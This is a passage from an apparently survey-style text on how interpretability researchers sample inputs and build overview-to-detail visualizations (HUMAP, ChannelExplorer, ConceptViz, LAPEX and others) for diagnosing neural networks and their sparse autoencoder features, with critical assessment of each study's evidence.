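| Gaussian mixture, stretched clouds | Both ends of each ranked list | 48 of 512 | 4 of 108 |
| Max-margin | Both ends of each ranked list | 85 of 512 | 18 of 107 |

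(The printed total for the visualization-aware galaxy sample is 496 images, which looks like a misprint, since 5% of the set is about 106.)

The max-margin sample contained 85 of the 107 MNIST errors, while a typical uniform sample would contain about five. The max-margin sample also scored best on all three types of question. The boundary tree came second on questions about the most active neurons and their distribution, but it concentrated so heavily on borderline images that it did worse on average activations for the galaxies. The grid, which spreads the sample evenly over the last layer, worked no better than uniform sampling.

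Precision for the 100 most active neurons was 0.98 on MNIST and 0.70 on Galaxy Zoo2, where the sample was smaller and the network about ten times larger. Increasing the Galaxy Zoo2 sample to 500 images raised precision to 0.85. These figures are inflated because the last hidden layer of each network has fewer than 100 neurons, so its top 100 includes every neuron. For the ten most active neurons, a stricter test, the best precision from a 5% sample was 0.8 on MNIST and 0.57 on Galaxy Zoo2.

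The tuning factor j mattered most for the questions about the most active neurons. Precision was lowest when the sample contained only exemplars (j = 0), rose as borderline images replaced them, and levelled off near j = 0.7. Average activations hardly depended on j. Mehta and colleagues tested j only at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so 0.7 is approximate. They also used 0.7 in the main comparison, on the same two data sets, which may make their method look slightly better than it is.

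The stratified baseline raises a more serious doubt. A confusion matrix is a table that counts each pairing of true and predicted class, such as 9s that the network classified as 4s. Stratifying by its cells is an obvious way to make sure the sample includes errors, but Mehta and colleagues drew from each cell in proportion to its size, so the sample included only 11. Building the matrix and fitting the max-margin classifier both require correct labels. An analyst who has labels for the test images can take all 107 errors and fill the other 400 or so places with correctly classified images. Nobody tested that sample, and given how missing errors affect the scores, it might have scored best.

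The ranking methods are more useful when new images have no labels. This makes the Gaussian mixture with stretched clouds more interesting, since it found 48 of the errors without using labels. It did worse on the galaxies, whose two classes are lopsided and overlap.

Both networks were tiny by current standards, with about 108,000 and 1.1 million parameters. *Toward Sampling for Deep Learning Model Diagnosis*, a short conference version of the work by Mehta, Portillo and colleagues, describes its evaluation as preliminary. No analyst took part in the evaluation in either version. The scores show how closely numbers from a sample match numbers from the full data, but not whether anyone diagnosed a fault sooner.

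A 5% sample also doesn't help much in finding the inputs that activate a given neuron most strongly, the task discussed in the previous section. A uniform 5% sample contains, on average, only 0.5 of the true top ten. *DeepEverest* (He, Daum and colleagues, 2021), a later system from the same university, finds the top inputs exactly. For each neuron, its index records only which band of activation strength each input falls into. A query then reruns the network on only the inputs that could be in the answer. The index takes less than 20% of the space needed to store all the activations, and it made individual queries up to 63 times faster.

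### Recovering the true error rate

Errors make up 16.6% of the max-margin sample but 1.07% of the MNIST test set, so the sample overstates how common errors are. Because the method always takes the ends of each list, most images have no chance of selection, and no calculation on the sample alone can correct this bias.

Random selection with known chances avoids this problem. Suppose an analyst splits the 10,000 MNIST images into 500 borderline ones, with 90 errors, and 9,500 others, with 17 errors, and draws 250 at random from each group. The sample will contain about 45 errors, which is plenty to study. The raw error rate in the sample is about 9%, but weighting each group by its true size gives

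(500 × 0.18 + 9,500 × 0.0018) / 10,000 ≈ 1.07%.

This estimate would typically be off by about 0.26 percentage points, compared with 0.45 for a uniform sample of the same size. In this invented case, the analyst gets more errors to look at and a better estimate of how common they are.

Mehta and colleagues tried a random version of their method that weighted each image in the selection by the reciprocal of its ratio. It was not consistently better on the three families of questions, and its results varied more from draw to draw.

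*Active Testing* (2021) measures a model's accuracy with few labels. It selects test items at random but favours those likely to be informative, then corrects the average by giving more weight to items that had a low chance of selection. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models that classify text, using a second model that takes little compute to predict which items would be informative. Their estimates of model error typically had 32% lower squared error than estimates from uniform sampling.

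But the correction is fragile. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that it did not beat uniform sampling when models write out their answers. If the surrogate model that guides selection is confident about an item that the tested model gets wrong, that item is unlikely to be selected but gets a very large weight when it is, so a few such items can dominate the estimate. Liu and colleagues instead had the surrogate answer each question ten times, grouped the questions by how much those answers disagreed, and sampled at random within each group. This design, also used in the MNIST example above, gives an unbiased estimate even if the groups are poor, and it reduced squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling.

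### Keeping a plot faithful

Visualization-aware sampling, one of the eight techniques, has a different aim. Park, Cafarella and Mozafari (2015), in *Visualization-Aware Sampling for Very Large Databases*, wanted scatterplots of millions of points to load quickly and still look right when the user zooms in. (Maps with several levels of detail approach zooming differently.) They define the loss at a location x on the plot as

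loss(x) = 1 / Σ κ(x, s), with κ(x, s) = exp(−‖x − s‖² / ε²),

where the sum runs over the sampled points s, and ε is about a hundredth of the largest distance in the data. The loss is small where there are sampled points nearby, and each extra point in the same spot helps less than the one before. Adding up the loss over the whole plot leads, after some approximation, to a simple rule: choose the sample that minimises

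Σ exp(−‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² / 2ε²)

over all pairs of sampled points. Two points in the same place add 1 to this sum, while two points 4ε apart add only 0.0003, so the best sample is well spread out.

Finding the exact optimum is impractically slow. The algorithm starts with a random sample and reads through the data one point at a time. It adds each new point to the sample, then removes the point that now contributes most to the sum.

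Park and colleagues tested the results on about 40 online workers, with samples of 100 to 100,000 points. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Task | Uniform | Stratified by location | Visualization-aware | Visualization-aware with counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the altitude at a marked place | 0.319 | 0.378 | 0.734 | Not tested |
| Find the densest and sparsest areas | 0.531 | 0.637 | 0.395 | 0.735 |
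| Count the clusters | 0.821 | 0.561 | 0.722 | 0.887 |

Spreading the sampled points out worked very well for reading values off a map, but it hid where the data was dense, and spreading alone did worst when people had to judge density. The improved method counted how many original points were nearer to each sampled point than to any other, and showed that count through the size of the dot or extra scattered dots. An analyst looking at a projection of activations could use the same counts to show true proportions while keeping rare regions visible.

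Mehta and colleagues found that visualization-aware sampling did about as well as stratifying by confusion matrix, although it doesn't use class information. The plain method flattens the density of the data, as the table shows, although they describe it as reproducing that density. It more likely did well because it reaches sparse regions that uniform sampling tends to miss. They also report that it took about a thousand times longer than their own methods on 2,118 galaxies. Their implementation may be part of the reason, because they say its running time grows with the square of the sample size, while the running time of a single pass of the published algorithm grows only in proportion to the sample size.

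Later experiments on scatterplots confirm that no single sampling method suits every purpose. *Evaluation of Sampling Methods for Scatterplots* (Yuan, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) tested seven techniques on 100 participants. Random sampling was the best at conveying which regions are dense, though the researchers had expected it to be the worst. Other methods preserved isolated points better, and blue noise sampling, which spaces points evenly, was best for overall shape. *Perception-Augmented Databases for Effective Visual Analytics* (Moumoulidou, Elhamdadi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that chooses points partly by predicting where viewers will look. In a study of 17 students, participants preferred its samples to those from every other method except blue noise sampling, which was slightly ahead overall but took 3.6 hours to pick 250 points from 3.5 million. All this evidence comes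 from ordinary data visualization, so it applies to how a map of activations looks but is little help in judging whether the points on it will reveal a model's faults.

### Which texts to keep for a language model

For language models, the method most similar to Mehta's is *AcTracer* (2024), which estimates accuracy from a sample of test inputs. It groups the inputs by the model's internal states and samples from each group, favouring groups where the results so far vary most. It also uses the model's outputs, because early experiments with internal states alone gave unreliable estimates.

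Most interpretability work on language models samples more simply. *ICA Lens* (2026) takes one million activations from random token positions in a general collection of text. Random sampling is reasonable for finding common patterns but less so for finding extremes, because a single kind of text can supply all the highest values. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) groups its 5,000 texts by type, including code, formal writing and several languages, so that no one domain dominates.

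Storage limits how many activations can be kept. *Llama Scope* (2024) reports that a token takes up 2 bytes as text and about 8,000 bytes as an activation from one place in the model. It saved no activations, but generated them as needed and shuffled them in a temporary buffer. *Gemma Scope* (2024) instead stored about 17 pebibytes (roughly 19 million gigabytes) of activations, after calculating that keeping them for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once.

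Analysts who only want to look up similar activations can use much less data. *LatentLens* (2026) interprets a language model's representations of pieces of an image by finding the most similar activations in a stored collection of text. With the full collection, 72% of the pieces were interpretable, compared with 67% using a random 1% of the collection and 58% using a random 0.1%.

However, random thinning keeps the mixture of texts roughly the same, and a gap in the mixture can do more harm. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 randomly chosen documents, each with its surrounding text. Their system, HARP, gives an AI agent an unlabelled activation and lets it search the store for similar ones, form a hypothesis about what the activation represents, subtract that concept and search again. HARP matched or beat SAEs on all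 the tasks they tried. But when the activations came from summaries of bills in the US Congress, the agent found nothing close to the subject of the bill, because the random documents included too little legal text. Adding a small set of legal documents, none of them from the test, restored good performance, whereas an SAE with the same gap in its training data would have needed retraining.

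## Moving between overview and detail

Even a well-chosen sample can be too large to take in at once. If 1,000 inputs pass through a layer of 1,000 neurons, the layer outputs a million numbers, too many to display legibly on any screen. Tools therefore let the analyst switch between broad views, which show many inputs or units in little detail, and narrow views, which show a few in high detail.

### Three scales of breadth

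A view can be broad in how many inputs it covers, in how many units it covers, or in how much it averages together. These are separate scales. Suppose the typo unit is one of 16,384 features in an SAE. It could appear in any of these views:

| View | Inputs | Units | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| The typo feature's ten strongest snippets | 10 | 1 | None |
| A histogram of its activations on a million tokens | 1,000,000 | 1 | None, but the text disappears |
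| Every feature's activation at one "recieve" | 1 | 16,384 | None |
| Every feature's average activation over 500 emails | 500 | 16,384 | One average per feature |

The histogram covers many inputs but few units. An analyst who moves from it to the view of a single "recieve" sees fewer inputs but more units.

Averaging is the easiest of the three to overlook, because an average looks just like a single activation and takes up no more room. A feature that averages 0.72 over the emails may output 0.72 on every email, or 7.2 on a tenth of them and 0 on the rest. Only a view of individual emails can distinguish these cases. Averaging hides rare features the most. A feature that outputs 7.2 on one token in 10,000 and 0 on the rest averages 0.00072 per token, which would look blank on almost any colour scale.

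### From single inputs to whole classes

ActiVis, the system for Facebook's engineers, has a table in which each column is a neuron and each row is either one input or the average over a group that the user defines. Next to the table, a t-SNE map shows each input as a dot. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017, *ACTIVIS*) designed the system with more than 15 of the company's engineers, researchers and data scientists. Some of them liked to follow familiar test cases through a model, and others preferred to compare groups, such as articles on different topics.

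The time needed to compute the averages grows linearly with the number of inputs, and the team tested the system on a data set of 5 million inputs. Users can choose single inputs from an on-screen sample of about 1,000 and add their own test cases to it.

Besides case studies with Facebook staff, the paper describes an invented user, Susan, whose network sorts questions into six types. In the table, the average rows for the six types look clearly different, which suggests that the network separates them well. But the map of individual questions shows that the types overlap, which the averages had hidden. Susan finds that the network often mistakes questions about numbers for requests for a description, and that many of these begin with "What is". She groups all questions that begin this way, sees no pattern in their average row, and concludes that the network may not have learned to tell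 their purposes apart.

The average alone doesn't support that conclusion. "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" and a request for a description should activate different neurons, so averaging them would blur the row even if the network separated them perfectly. Susan could check by splitting the group by correct type.

*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) extends the summary of a class to a graph of channels and the connections between them. Hohman, Park and colleagues ran the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, through Inception V1. For each image, Summit records only the most active channels in each layer, then counts how many of a class's images had each channel among the most active. It does the same for connections, counting which channels in the previous layer contributed most. Each class's graph shows channels as points and influential connections as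 lines, trimmed to the most important parts. A separate map shows all 1,000 classes, and an analyst can start there and open the graph of any class.

The graph for the tench, a kind of fish, includes a channel that responds to hands holding a fish, with input from channels for scales, people and fish. Anglers often pose with their catch, so the network presumably learned to use the angler as evidence of a tench. A person looking at one photograph at a time could easily miss this, because a hand in any single picture might be a coincidence.

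Counting is less sensitive to outliers than averaging, since a single image with enormous activations could dominate an average but adds only one to a count. However, a count ignores how strongly a channel activated, and neither method records which channels were active together. If half the tench photographs showed anglers and the other half showed fish in water, the graph would contain channels for both hands and water but wouldn't show that they came from different photographs.

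Activation Atlas, published by Shan Carter and colleagues in 2019, is broader still, because it doesn't divide the images by class. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) describes the atlas as collecting activations from random positions in images and arranging them with UMAP. Each activation is a list with one number per channel, and each picture on the finished map represents an average of such lists. The atlas covers many inputs and every channel in a layer, but it relies on heavy averaging. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues object that an analyst can't use it to examine an individual image, which debugging usually requires. Hohman and colleagues also list reliance on random sampling among the weaknesses of earlier overviews. Even if an unusual activation enters the sample, averaging may hide it.

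### From the whole model to one channel

ChannelExplorer links views of an image-processing network, its layers and their channels. The analyst first chooses some classes and a few images from each. The version published in 2026 can pick the images automatically, taking one from each cluster of activations. The tool then shows the network as a diagram of its layers. The analyst usually starts near the output and works backwards, opening one layer at a time to find where two classes become hard to tell apart.

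Opening a layer reveals a scatterplot with a dot for each image, and a matrix that compares every pair of images. To build the matrix, ChannelExplorer reduces each channel to one number, by default the sum of its stronger activations regardless of sign or position. It then lists each image's most active channels and computes the Jaccard similarity of two lists A and B:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If two lists of ten channels share four, their union has 16 channels and their similarity is 4/16, or 0.25. The tool also uses these similarities to arrange the classes in a tree. At the most detailed level, a heatmap has one row per channel and one column per image, with the channels that differ most between classes at the top by default.

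In one example, Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen start with 50 ImageNet classes. The tree groups them into fish, birds, other animals and man-made objects, and the researchers narrow the selection to ibex, bighorn, bison, ox and cat. With ten images per class, the matrix shows that bison resemble oxen and ibex resemble bighorns. With 20 images per class, the scatterplot splits the oxen into musk oxen and bulls, and the bison into animals in cold and hot places. They then use the network to sort the full data set by these subgroups, correct the result by hand and retrain the final layer with 1,002 classes. The network's accuracy does not change.

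The example also shows a trade-off between the number of classes and the number of images from each. The scatterplot can show about 500 images without much clutter, but the matrix and heatmap become hard to read beyond about 50. An analyst can fill the 50 with five images from each of ten classes, ten from each of five, or 50 from one. In another example, the researchers loaded 50 images from the class "tiger cat" and noticed a separate cluster of mislabelled tigers. If one image in twenty were a tiger, a random sample of five would contain none 77% of the time.

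Nine graduate students tried the tool in hour-long sessions, using 25 images from five classes. They all agreed that the two kinds of shark were the most easily confused, and blamed a similar range of layers. When asked to find channels that didn't help classification, everyone chose from the bottom half of the heatmap, and removing those channels did no harm. But the tool had already sorted the channels by how well they separated the classes. The researchers also found that removing up to 74% of the channels in that layer lowered average precision only from 0.500 to 0.498, so nearly any choice from the bottom half would have looked successful.

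### How a map can have several levels

Classes make convenient groups, but most SAE features and many inputs don't come with labels. Marcílio-Jr, Eler and colleagues (2021), in *HUMAP*, describe a way to build a map with several levels from the data alone. The top level shows only landmarks, which are points chosen to represent their neighbours, and the analyst can open any landmark to see the points it represents. HUMAP builds the levels from the bottom up:

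1. Link each point to its k nearest neighbours, measured in the original high-dimensional space.
2. Give each link from point i to point j the weight wᵢⱼ = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ), where dᵢⱼ is the distance, ρᵢ is the distance from i to its closest neighbour, and σᵢ adjusts for how crowded the surroundings are.
3. Divide each weight by the total for all links leaving i. The results are the probabilities of stepping from i to each of its neighbours.
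4. Start ten random walks of ten steps from every point, and count how many end at each point.
5. Keep the points with the highest counts as landmarks. The user decides how many.
6. Assign every other point to a landmark. The points assigned to a landmark form its region of influence.

In a small example, six points lie on a line, with A at 0, B at 2, C at 5, D at 9, E at 12 and F at 14. Each point has two neighbours. HUMAP would fit σ separately for each point, but here it is fixed at 2 to keep the arithmetic simple.

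| From | Closest neighbour | Second neighbour | Chance of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, distance 2, weight 1 | C, distance 5, weight 0.22 | B 82%, C 18% |
| B | A, distance 2, weight 1 | C, distance 3, weight 0.61 | A 62%, C 38% |
| C | B, distance 3, weight 1 | D, distance 4, weight 0.61 | B 62%, D 38% |

D, E and F mirror C, B and A. Of the 60 walks, about 12 should end at each of B and E, ten at each of C and D, and eight at each of A and F. If the analyst asks for two landmarks, they will most likely be B and E. B represents A and C, and E represents D and F. The top level of the map then has two dots, and opening B reveals A, B and C.

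Chance could put C ahead of B, since their expected counts differ by only about two. A large data set doesn't remove this randomness, because the average stays at ten walks per point. The randomness matters little when the points are close neighbours, since either can represent the area.

To position the landmarks on the top level, HUMAP measures how similar they are. It starts more random walks from the other points and lists, for each landmark, the points whose walks reached it. Suppose walks from C and D reach both B and E, walks from A reach only B, and walks from F reach only E. Then B's list is A, C and D, and E's list is C, D and F. Two of the three points in each list are shared, so the similarity is 2/3 and the dissimilarity is 1/3. HUMAP then applies the weight formula again, this time to these dissimilarities, and draws the map with UMAP's layout method.

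This procedure tends to hide isolated points. For example, a point G at 30 would have F and E as its nearest neighbours, but would not be among the two nearest neighbours of any other point. No walk could end at G, so it could never become a landmark, and the analyst would find it only by opening E's region. *ExplorerTree*, another method from Marcílio-Jr, Eler and colleagues (2021), is less likely to hide such a point. It lays a grid over a two-dimensional projection, takes one candidate from every occupied cell and then removes redundant candidates. But its levels depend on a projection that may have misplaced points, whereas HUMAP chooses its landmarks in the original space.

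When the analyst opens a region, HUMAP starts from the landmarks' existing positions and lets them move only a hundredth as far as usual. An earlier method, HSNE, lays out each level from scratch, so a cluster on the left of one map may appear on the right of the next. Restricting movement in HUMAP keeps the layout stable, but the map of the full data set then matches the original distances less well than when all points can move freely.

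Marcílio-Jr and colleagues tried HUMAP on the activations of a small network that classifies 70,000 pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. Opening the cluster of bags showed that the network represented bags with visible handles differently from those without. The researchers compared HUMAP with other methods using numerical measures of how faithful the maps are. They left for future work experiments on whether stable positions help people.

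### A map of a language model's features

In March 2026, Marcílio-Jr and Eler applied HUMAP to SAE features in a tool called Concept Explorer. They used 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2, a small open language model. GPT5-mini wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature from its 16 strongest examples, and another model turned each explanation into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. HUMAP then arranged these lists on a map, where larger circles show landmarks that represent more features. Clicking a feature shows its explanation and examples.

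In the paper's use case, one landmark represents 20 features that respond to symbols and markers. Opening it separates features for programming symbols from those for list separators and those for placeholders and code annotations. Elsewhere on the map, a cluster about punctuation contains a feature for dashes and list markers. The researchers describe this feature as rare, in the sense that few features have similar explanations, but it may be active quite often because dashes are common in text.

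Concept Explorer maps the text of explanations, so two features are neighbours if the language model described them in similar words, regardless of what the features do inside SmolLM2. Any error in the explanations therefore carries over to the overview. This seems to have happened in the results. The prompt for GPT5-mini marked each active word with double angle brackets, and several of its explanations describe the feature as responding to words or symbols inside double angle brackets. One of the groups revealed by opening the landmark also includes such brackets as a kind of placeholder. GPT5-mini probably mistook the prompt's markings for part of the text, and the mistake then appeared on the map as a concept in SmolLM2.

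The 16 strongest examples show only a feature's highest activations, so even an accurate reading of them could put the feature in the wrong part of the map. An analyst can catch such errors by reading the examples, but only after deciding to open that feature. Marcílio-Jr and Eler present no user study, so it is unknown whether people find more with this map than with a list and a search box.

### Map everything or start from chosen concepts

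*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues against showing all features at once. Many features are of low quality or mix unrelated meanings, so much of a complete map is noise. The paper also points out that UMAP can place similar features far apart and dissimilar ones close together. It recommends "focused exploration", in which the analyst starts with a list of well-defined concepts and looks only at the features that match them.

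SAE Semantic Explorer works with about 65,000 features from each of 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. It has two lists, one of 1,448 concepts in 53 categories, such as mammals and food, and one of 1,683 academic subjects. The tool retrieves features whose explanations resemble a concept, which is one way for users to state what they are looking for.

It then shows the retrieved features in a UMAP projection and in a graph made with a method called ball mapper. Ball mapper covers the points with overlapping balls of a certain radius in the original space, draws a node for each ball and links two nodes if their balls share a point. In one case, two features about music albums were each other's nearest neighbours in the original space. UMAP distorted their closeness, but they shared a node in the graph. Another node contained features for sugar, honey and bees, on the border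 between food and animals.

The graph also depends on its settings. In the middle layers, UMAP showed two large clusters where ball mapper showed many small ones. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign of more varied specialisation. But by default, the tool shrinks the balls until none holds more than five features. Smaller balls overlap less, so that limit may cause some of the fragmentation.

The best argument for a global map is that it can show analysts concepts they wouldn't have thought to list. A feature for dashes would probably match nothing on a list of animals, foods and other objects, but someone browsing a complete map could find it. A curated list suits an analyst who already has a question, such as whether a model separates food from animals in its later layers. It also puts fewer points on the screen, which makes individual relationships easier to check.

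Yan and colleagues acknowledge that choosing concepts doesn't remove the dependence on explanations. A feature with a wrong explanation may be missing from the results, and a poor feature may still match a concept well. When they searched for "fox", the tool kept returning features about Fox News, and the nearest neighbour was a wolf feature. In Concept Explorer, a bad explanation can also put a feature in the wrong place on the map. SAE Semantic Explorer avoids this by positioning features by their directions in the model.

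Which approach is better depends on how many important features an analyst's list would miss. Neither paper measures this, and both support their approach with selected examples. A reasonable compromise would be to use a global map to find candidates for the list, then examine those candidates in the original space.

### Why flat maps distort distances

Some distortion is unavoidable. At most three points on a flat surface can all be the same distance from one another, while a space with 1,000 dimensions can hold 1,001 such points. If four equally similar features form a square on a map, the diagonals are 41% longer than the sides, so two of the six pairs look less similar than the others. SAEs often have tens of thousands of features, so a map of them must distort many more similarities in this way.

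Methods differ in how they balance local and global structure. Because t-SNE and UMAP favour close neighbours, the gap between two distant clusters may mean little. One measure of a map's quality, neighbourhood preservation, is the share of each point's k nearest neighbours in the original space that are still among its k nearest on the map. If a feature keeps 18 of its 30 nearest neighbours, its score is 0.6. Another measure, DEMaP, compares the ranking of distances across the whole map with their ranking along the neighbour graph in the original space. A map can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, HUMAP preserved close neighbours much less well than HSNE on a data set of embryonic cells, which its developers attribute to HUMAP not focusing only on local structure.

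The projection method can also change between versions of a tool. In 2025, ChannelExplorer used UMAP by default because it was faster and had fewer settings to adjust. The 2026 version uses t-SNE, partly because most similar tools do. An analyst who opened the same images in both versions would see the same activations arranged differently.

ChannelExplorer gives analysts several ways to check the projected map. It groups the images by their original distances and outlines each group, so a dot that the projection has misplaced still appears inside its group's outline. In one case, the outlines showed that two classes that overlapped on the map were separate in the original space. The clustering can also make mistakes, and users can rerun it from different starting points. To compare two images exactly, analysts can use the similarity matrix, which doesn't rely on the projection. These checks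 are worth making whenever a conclusion depends on how far apart two dots are.

### Generating inputs between the dots

A projection normally shows only existing inputs, with empty gaps between the dots. In *From Embeddings to Exploration*, Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026) fill these gaps with new images. Their tool, LAPEX, uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which is a pair of networks. The first turns an image into a short list of numbers, called its code, and the second rebuilds the image from that code. Training encourages nearby codes to produce similar images, so the second network can also generate a plausible new image from a code that belongs to no real image.

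Suppose the analyst picks a sneaker with code z₁ and an ankle boot with code z₂. A slider sets t between 0 and 1, and the VAE draws the image for the code

z(t) = (1 − t) z₁ + t z₂.

At each position, LAPEX feeds the generated image to the classifier under study and displays the predicted label. If the label changes from sneaker to boot at t = 0.6, the analyst can compare the images on either side and guess what caused the change. The tool can also fill the map with a grid of generated images and colour each square by the classifier's prediction.

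The predictions come from the real classifier, but the VAE determines which images it classifies. The VAE was trained on the classifier's training images, not its activations. Another VAE might make the shoe taller first and darker later, and the label might then change at a different point, for what looks like a different reason. The slider therefore shows how the classifier responds to this particular series of images, not its overall boundary between sneakers and boots. Vanbrabant and colleagues say that the generated space does not faithfully represent the classifier's decisions, and that users should treat their findings as hypotheses.

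As a check on the VAE, LAPEX shows the classifier's prediction for each real image next to its prediction for the VAE's reconstruction. If the two differ, the VAE has changed something that affects the prediction, and the images generated nearby deserve little trust. An analyst could also repeat the test with a second VAE, or look for real images close to the point where the label changes. If an effect appears in both of these checks, it probably comes from the classifier.

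The grid is also limited for complicated images such as pictures of clothing, because the VAE's codes for them have 16 numbers and a two-dimensional grid covers only one flat slice through the space of codes.

Sixteen people with a background in computer science tried both LAPEX and an ordinary t-SNE map. On a task about how to change an image so that the classifier would label it differently, they scored 63% with the t-SNE map and 90% with LAPEX. Because the study was small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from about 4 to 52 percentage points. The displays also differed in their underlying data as well as in the generated images. The t-SNE map used the classifier's output activations, while LAPEX used the VAE's codes.

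Scores did not differ significantly on a task about where one class ends and another begins. But the eight people who used LAPEX first felt more confident when they switched to t-SNE, whose clusters look tidier. The researchers warn that such clear clusters can make people overconfident.

The generated images created a different problem by making an area with no real data look trustworthy. Participants ranked three areas of the map, one of which contained no real data, by how much they would trust the classifier there. After using LAPEX, nine of the 16 moved the empty area above an area that contained real images. The classifier was confident about the clean images that the VAE generated in the empty area and less consistent about the messy real ones. To prevent this mistake, Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend marking generated images clearly and showing how far each one is from the nearest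 real example.

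## When the analyst states what they are looking for

Instead of browsing maps and lists, analysts who know what they are looking for can tell the tool by typing a concept, marking part of an image, supplying an example or asking a question. These are forms of stated intent, as opposed to inferred intent, which a tool estimates from clicks and other behaviour. Stating an aim can narrow hundreds of thousands of features to a few dozen, but the result depends heavily on how the tool processes the request.

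| Form | What the analyst might give | What the tool does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Text query | "Misspelled words" | Compares it with written explanations of features |
| Marked region | The dome in a photograph of a mosque | Compares its activations with those of regions in other images |
| Example | One email full of typos | Compares it with other emails |
| Question | "How often is the model wrong about short emails?" | Translates it into a calculation |

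### Typing a concept

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, describe a tool for finding SAE features by typing a concept. It covers 26 layers of the language model Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features per layer, or about 426,000 in total. The features' explanations come from Neuronpedia, where GPT-4o-mini wrote them from strongly activating text. A search has six steps:

1. The analyst types a concept. An embedding model turns it into a list of 3,072 numbers that reflects its meaning, as it has already done for every explanation.
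2. ConceptViz computes the cosine similarity (one minus the cosine distance) between the query and every explanation, and shows the distribution of the top 2,000 matches on a chart.
3. GPT-4o suggests a clearer query, and the analyst compares the charts for the two wordings.
4. To help the analyst choose a layer, ConceptViz counts how many of the top 10, 100 and 1,000 matches come from each layer. It ranks the layers on each count and averages the three ranks.
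5. The analyst picks a feature from a map of that layer's explanations, reads its activating examples and types new sentences to see whether it fires.
6. The analyst changes the feature's activation while Gemma writes, by adding s × d to the layer's activations. Here d is the feature's direction, and s is positive to strengthen the feature or negative to suppress it.

In one demonstration, the user typed "plant", and GPT-4o suggested "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture". The user adopted this wording because it produced more close matches. That is a weak reason to prefer it, because a longer query can score higher just by being phrased more like an explanation. The new wording also narrowed the search to farming.

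The user then opened a feature with the explanation "references to plants and plant-related topics". For each feature, ConceptViz plots the activating examples by how strongly they activate it and how closely they match its explanation. One example with a high activation but a poor match used "plant" to mean a factory. The user concluded that the feature mainly recognises the word "plant", while associating it with botany.

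In the last step, the user had Gemma continue a sentence about a beautiful garden. Strengthening the feature produced more text about plants, and suppressing it shifted the continuation towards the surroundings and emotions. This shows that the feature affects what Gemma writes, but a sentence about a car maker would have been a better test of the factory meaning.

Some separate evidence suggests that changing a feature's activation helps people or models interpret it. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), an evaluator used an explanation of an image model's feature to predict which of two new images would activate the feature more strongly. Its predictions were more accurate in seven of eight settings when the explanation drew on images showing the effect of raising and lowering the feature's activation, in addition to the strongest and weakest examples.

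Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz on 12 computer science students who had done research on language models, three of whom had worked on explaining AI systems. After 20 minutes of training, the students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions". They then spent another 20 minutes exploring a concept of their choice, aiming to find and check at least one feature.

On a five-point scale, average ratings ranged from 4.33 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the overall workflow and for willingness to use the tool again. The query view scored 4.50 and the view for changing activations 4.58, though one student said they sometimes needed several attempts to learn anything useful from the second view. These ratings show that the students liked ConceptViz, but not that it led them to the right features. The study didn't compare ConceptViz with another tool, and the paper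 doesn't report how many students found a suitable feature for negative emotions.

### Marking a region

Some visual patterns are easier to point at than to describe. *Interactive Visual Feature Search* (Ulrich and Fong, 2024) presents a tool that lets the analyst highlight any part of an image and finds regions of other images that the network represents similarly.

The analyst chooses a layer, whose output for each image is a grid with a list of activations in every cell. The tool takes the cells under the highlighted region and joins their activations into one list, q. It then slides the same shape across the stored grid of every other image, builds a list d in the same way at each position, and ranks the positions by the cosine similarity between d and q.

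With the grids loaded into GPU memory, a search through 50,000 images takes about 0.26 seconds, so the analyst can quickly try one region after another. The search doesn't resize or rotate the shape, so the same object at twice the size may match poorly.

Ulrich and Fong used the tool to examine a classifier for chest X-rays. They highlighted the heart of a patient with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). Images of other patients with the condition tended to have higher similarity scores than images of patients without it. When they highlighted a lung instead, the two groups had almost identical scores. This suggests that the network represents the condition in the region of the heart, although the search alone doesn't show that the classifier uses that information.

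In another example, a classifier often mistook vehicles on snow for snowmobiles or snowploughs. Other researchers had edited the network to treat snow like asphalt. Before the edit, a search from a snowy road returned other objects on snow and ice, and afterwards it returned cars on asphalt. Ulrich and Fong describe the tool as qualitative and recommend combining it with measurements. They did not test it on users.

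### Placing examples around a ring

*AnchorViz* (Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues, 2019) lets analysts describe several concepts at once and see how the data falls between them. It is a tool for building text classifiers, and it shows each document as a dot inside a ring. The analyst creates an anchor on the ring from a document, by dragging it there, or from a list of words. The anchor pulls similar documents towards it. The tool doesn't show model internals, but the same display could work for activations.

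If anchor k sits at position Vₖ on the ring, and document i has similarity vₖ(i) to it, the document's position is

Σₖ [vₖ(i) / Σⱼ vⱼ(i)] Vₖ.

Suppose an anchor for restaurant menus is on the right of the ring and one for recipes is on the left. A page with similarities of 0.6 to menus and 0.2 to recipes has weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so it sits halfway between the centre and the menu anchor. A page with similarities of 0.06 and 0.02 sits in the same place, although it barely resembles either anchor. The position shows which anchor a document resembles more, but not how strong the resemblance is.

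The colour of each dot shows the classifier's prediction. If a recipe classifier labels a page near the menu anchor as a recipe, the page is worth opening because the label may be wrong.

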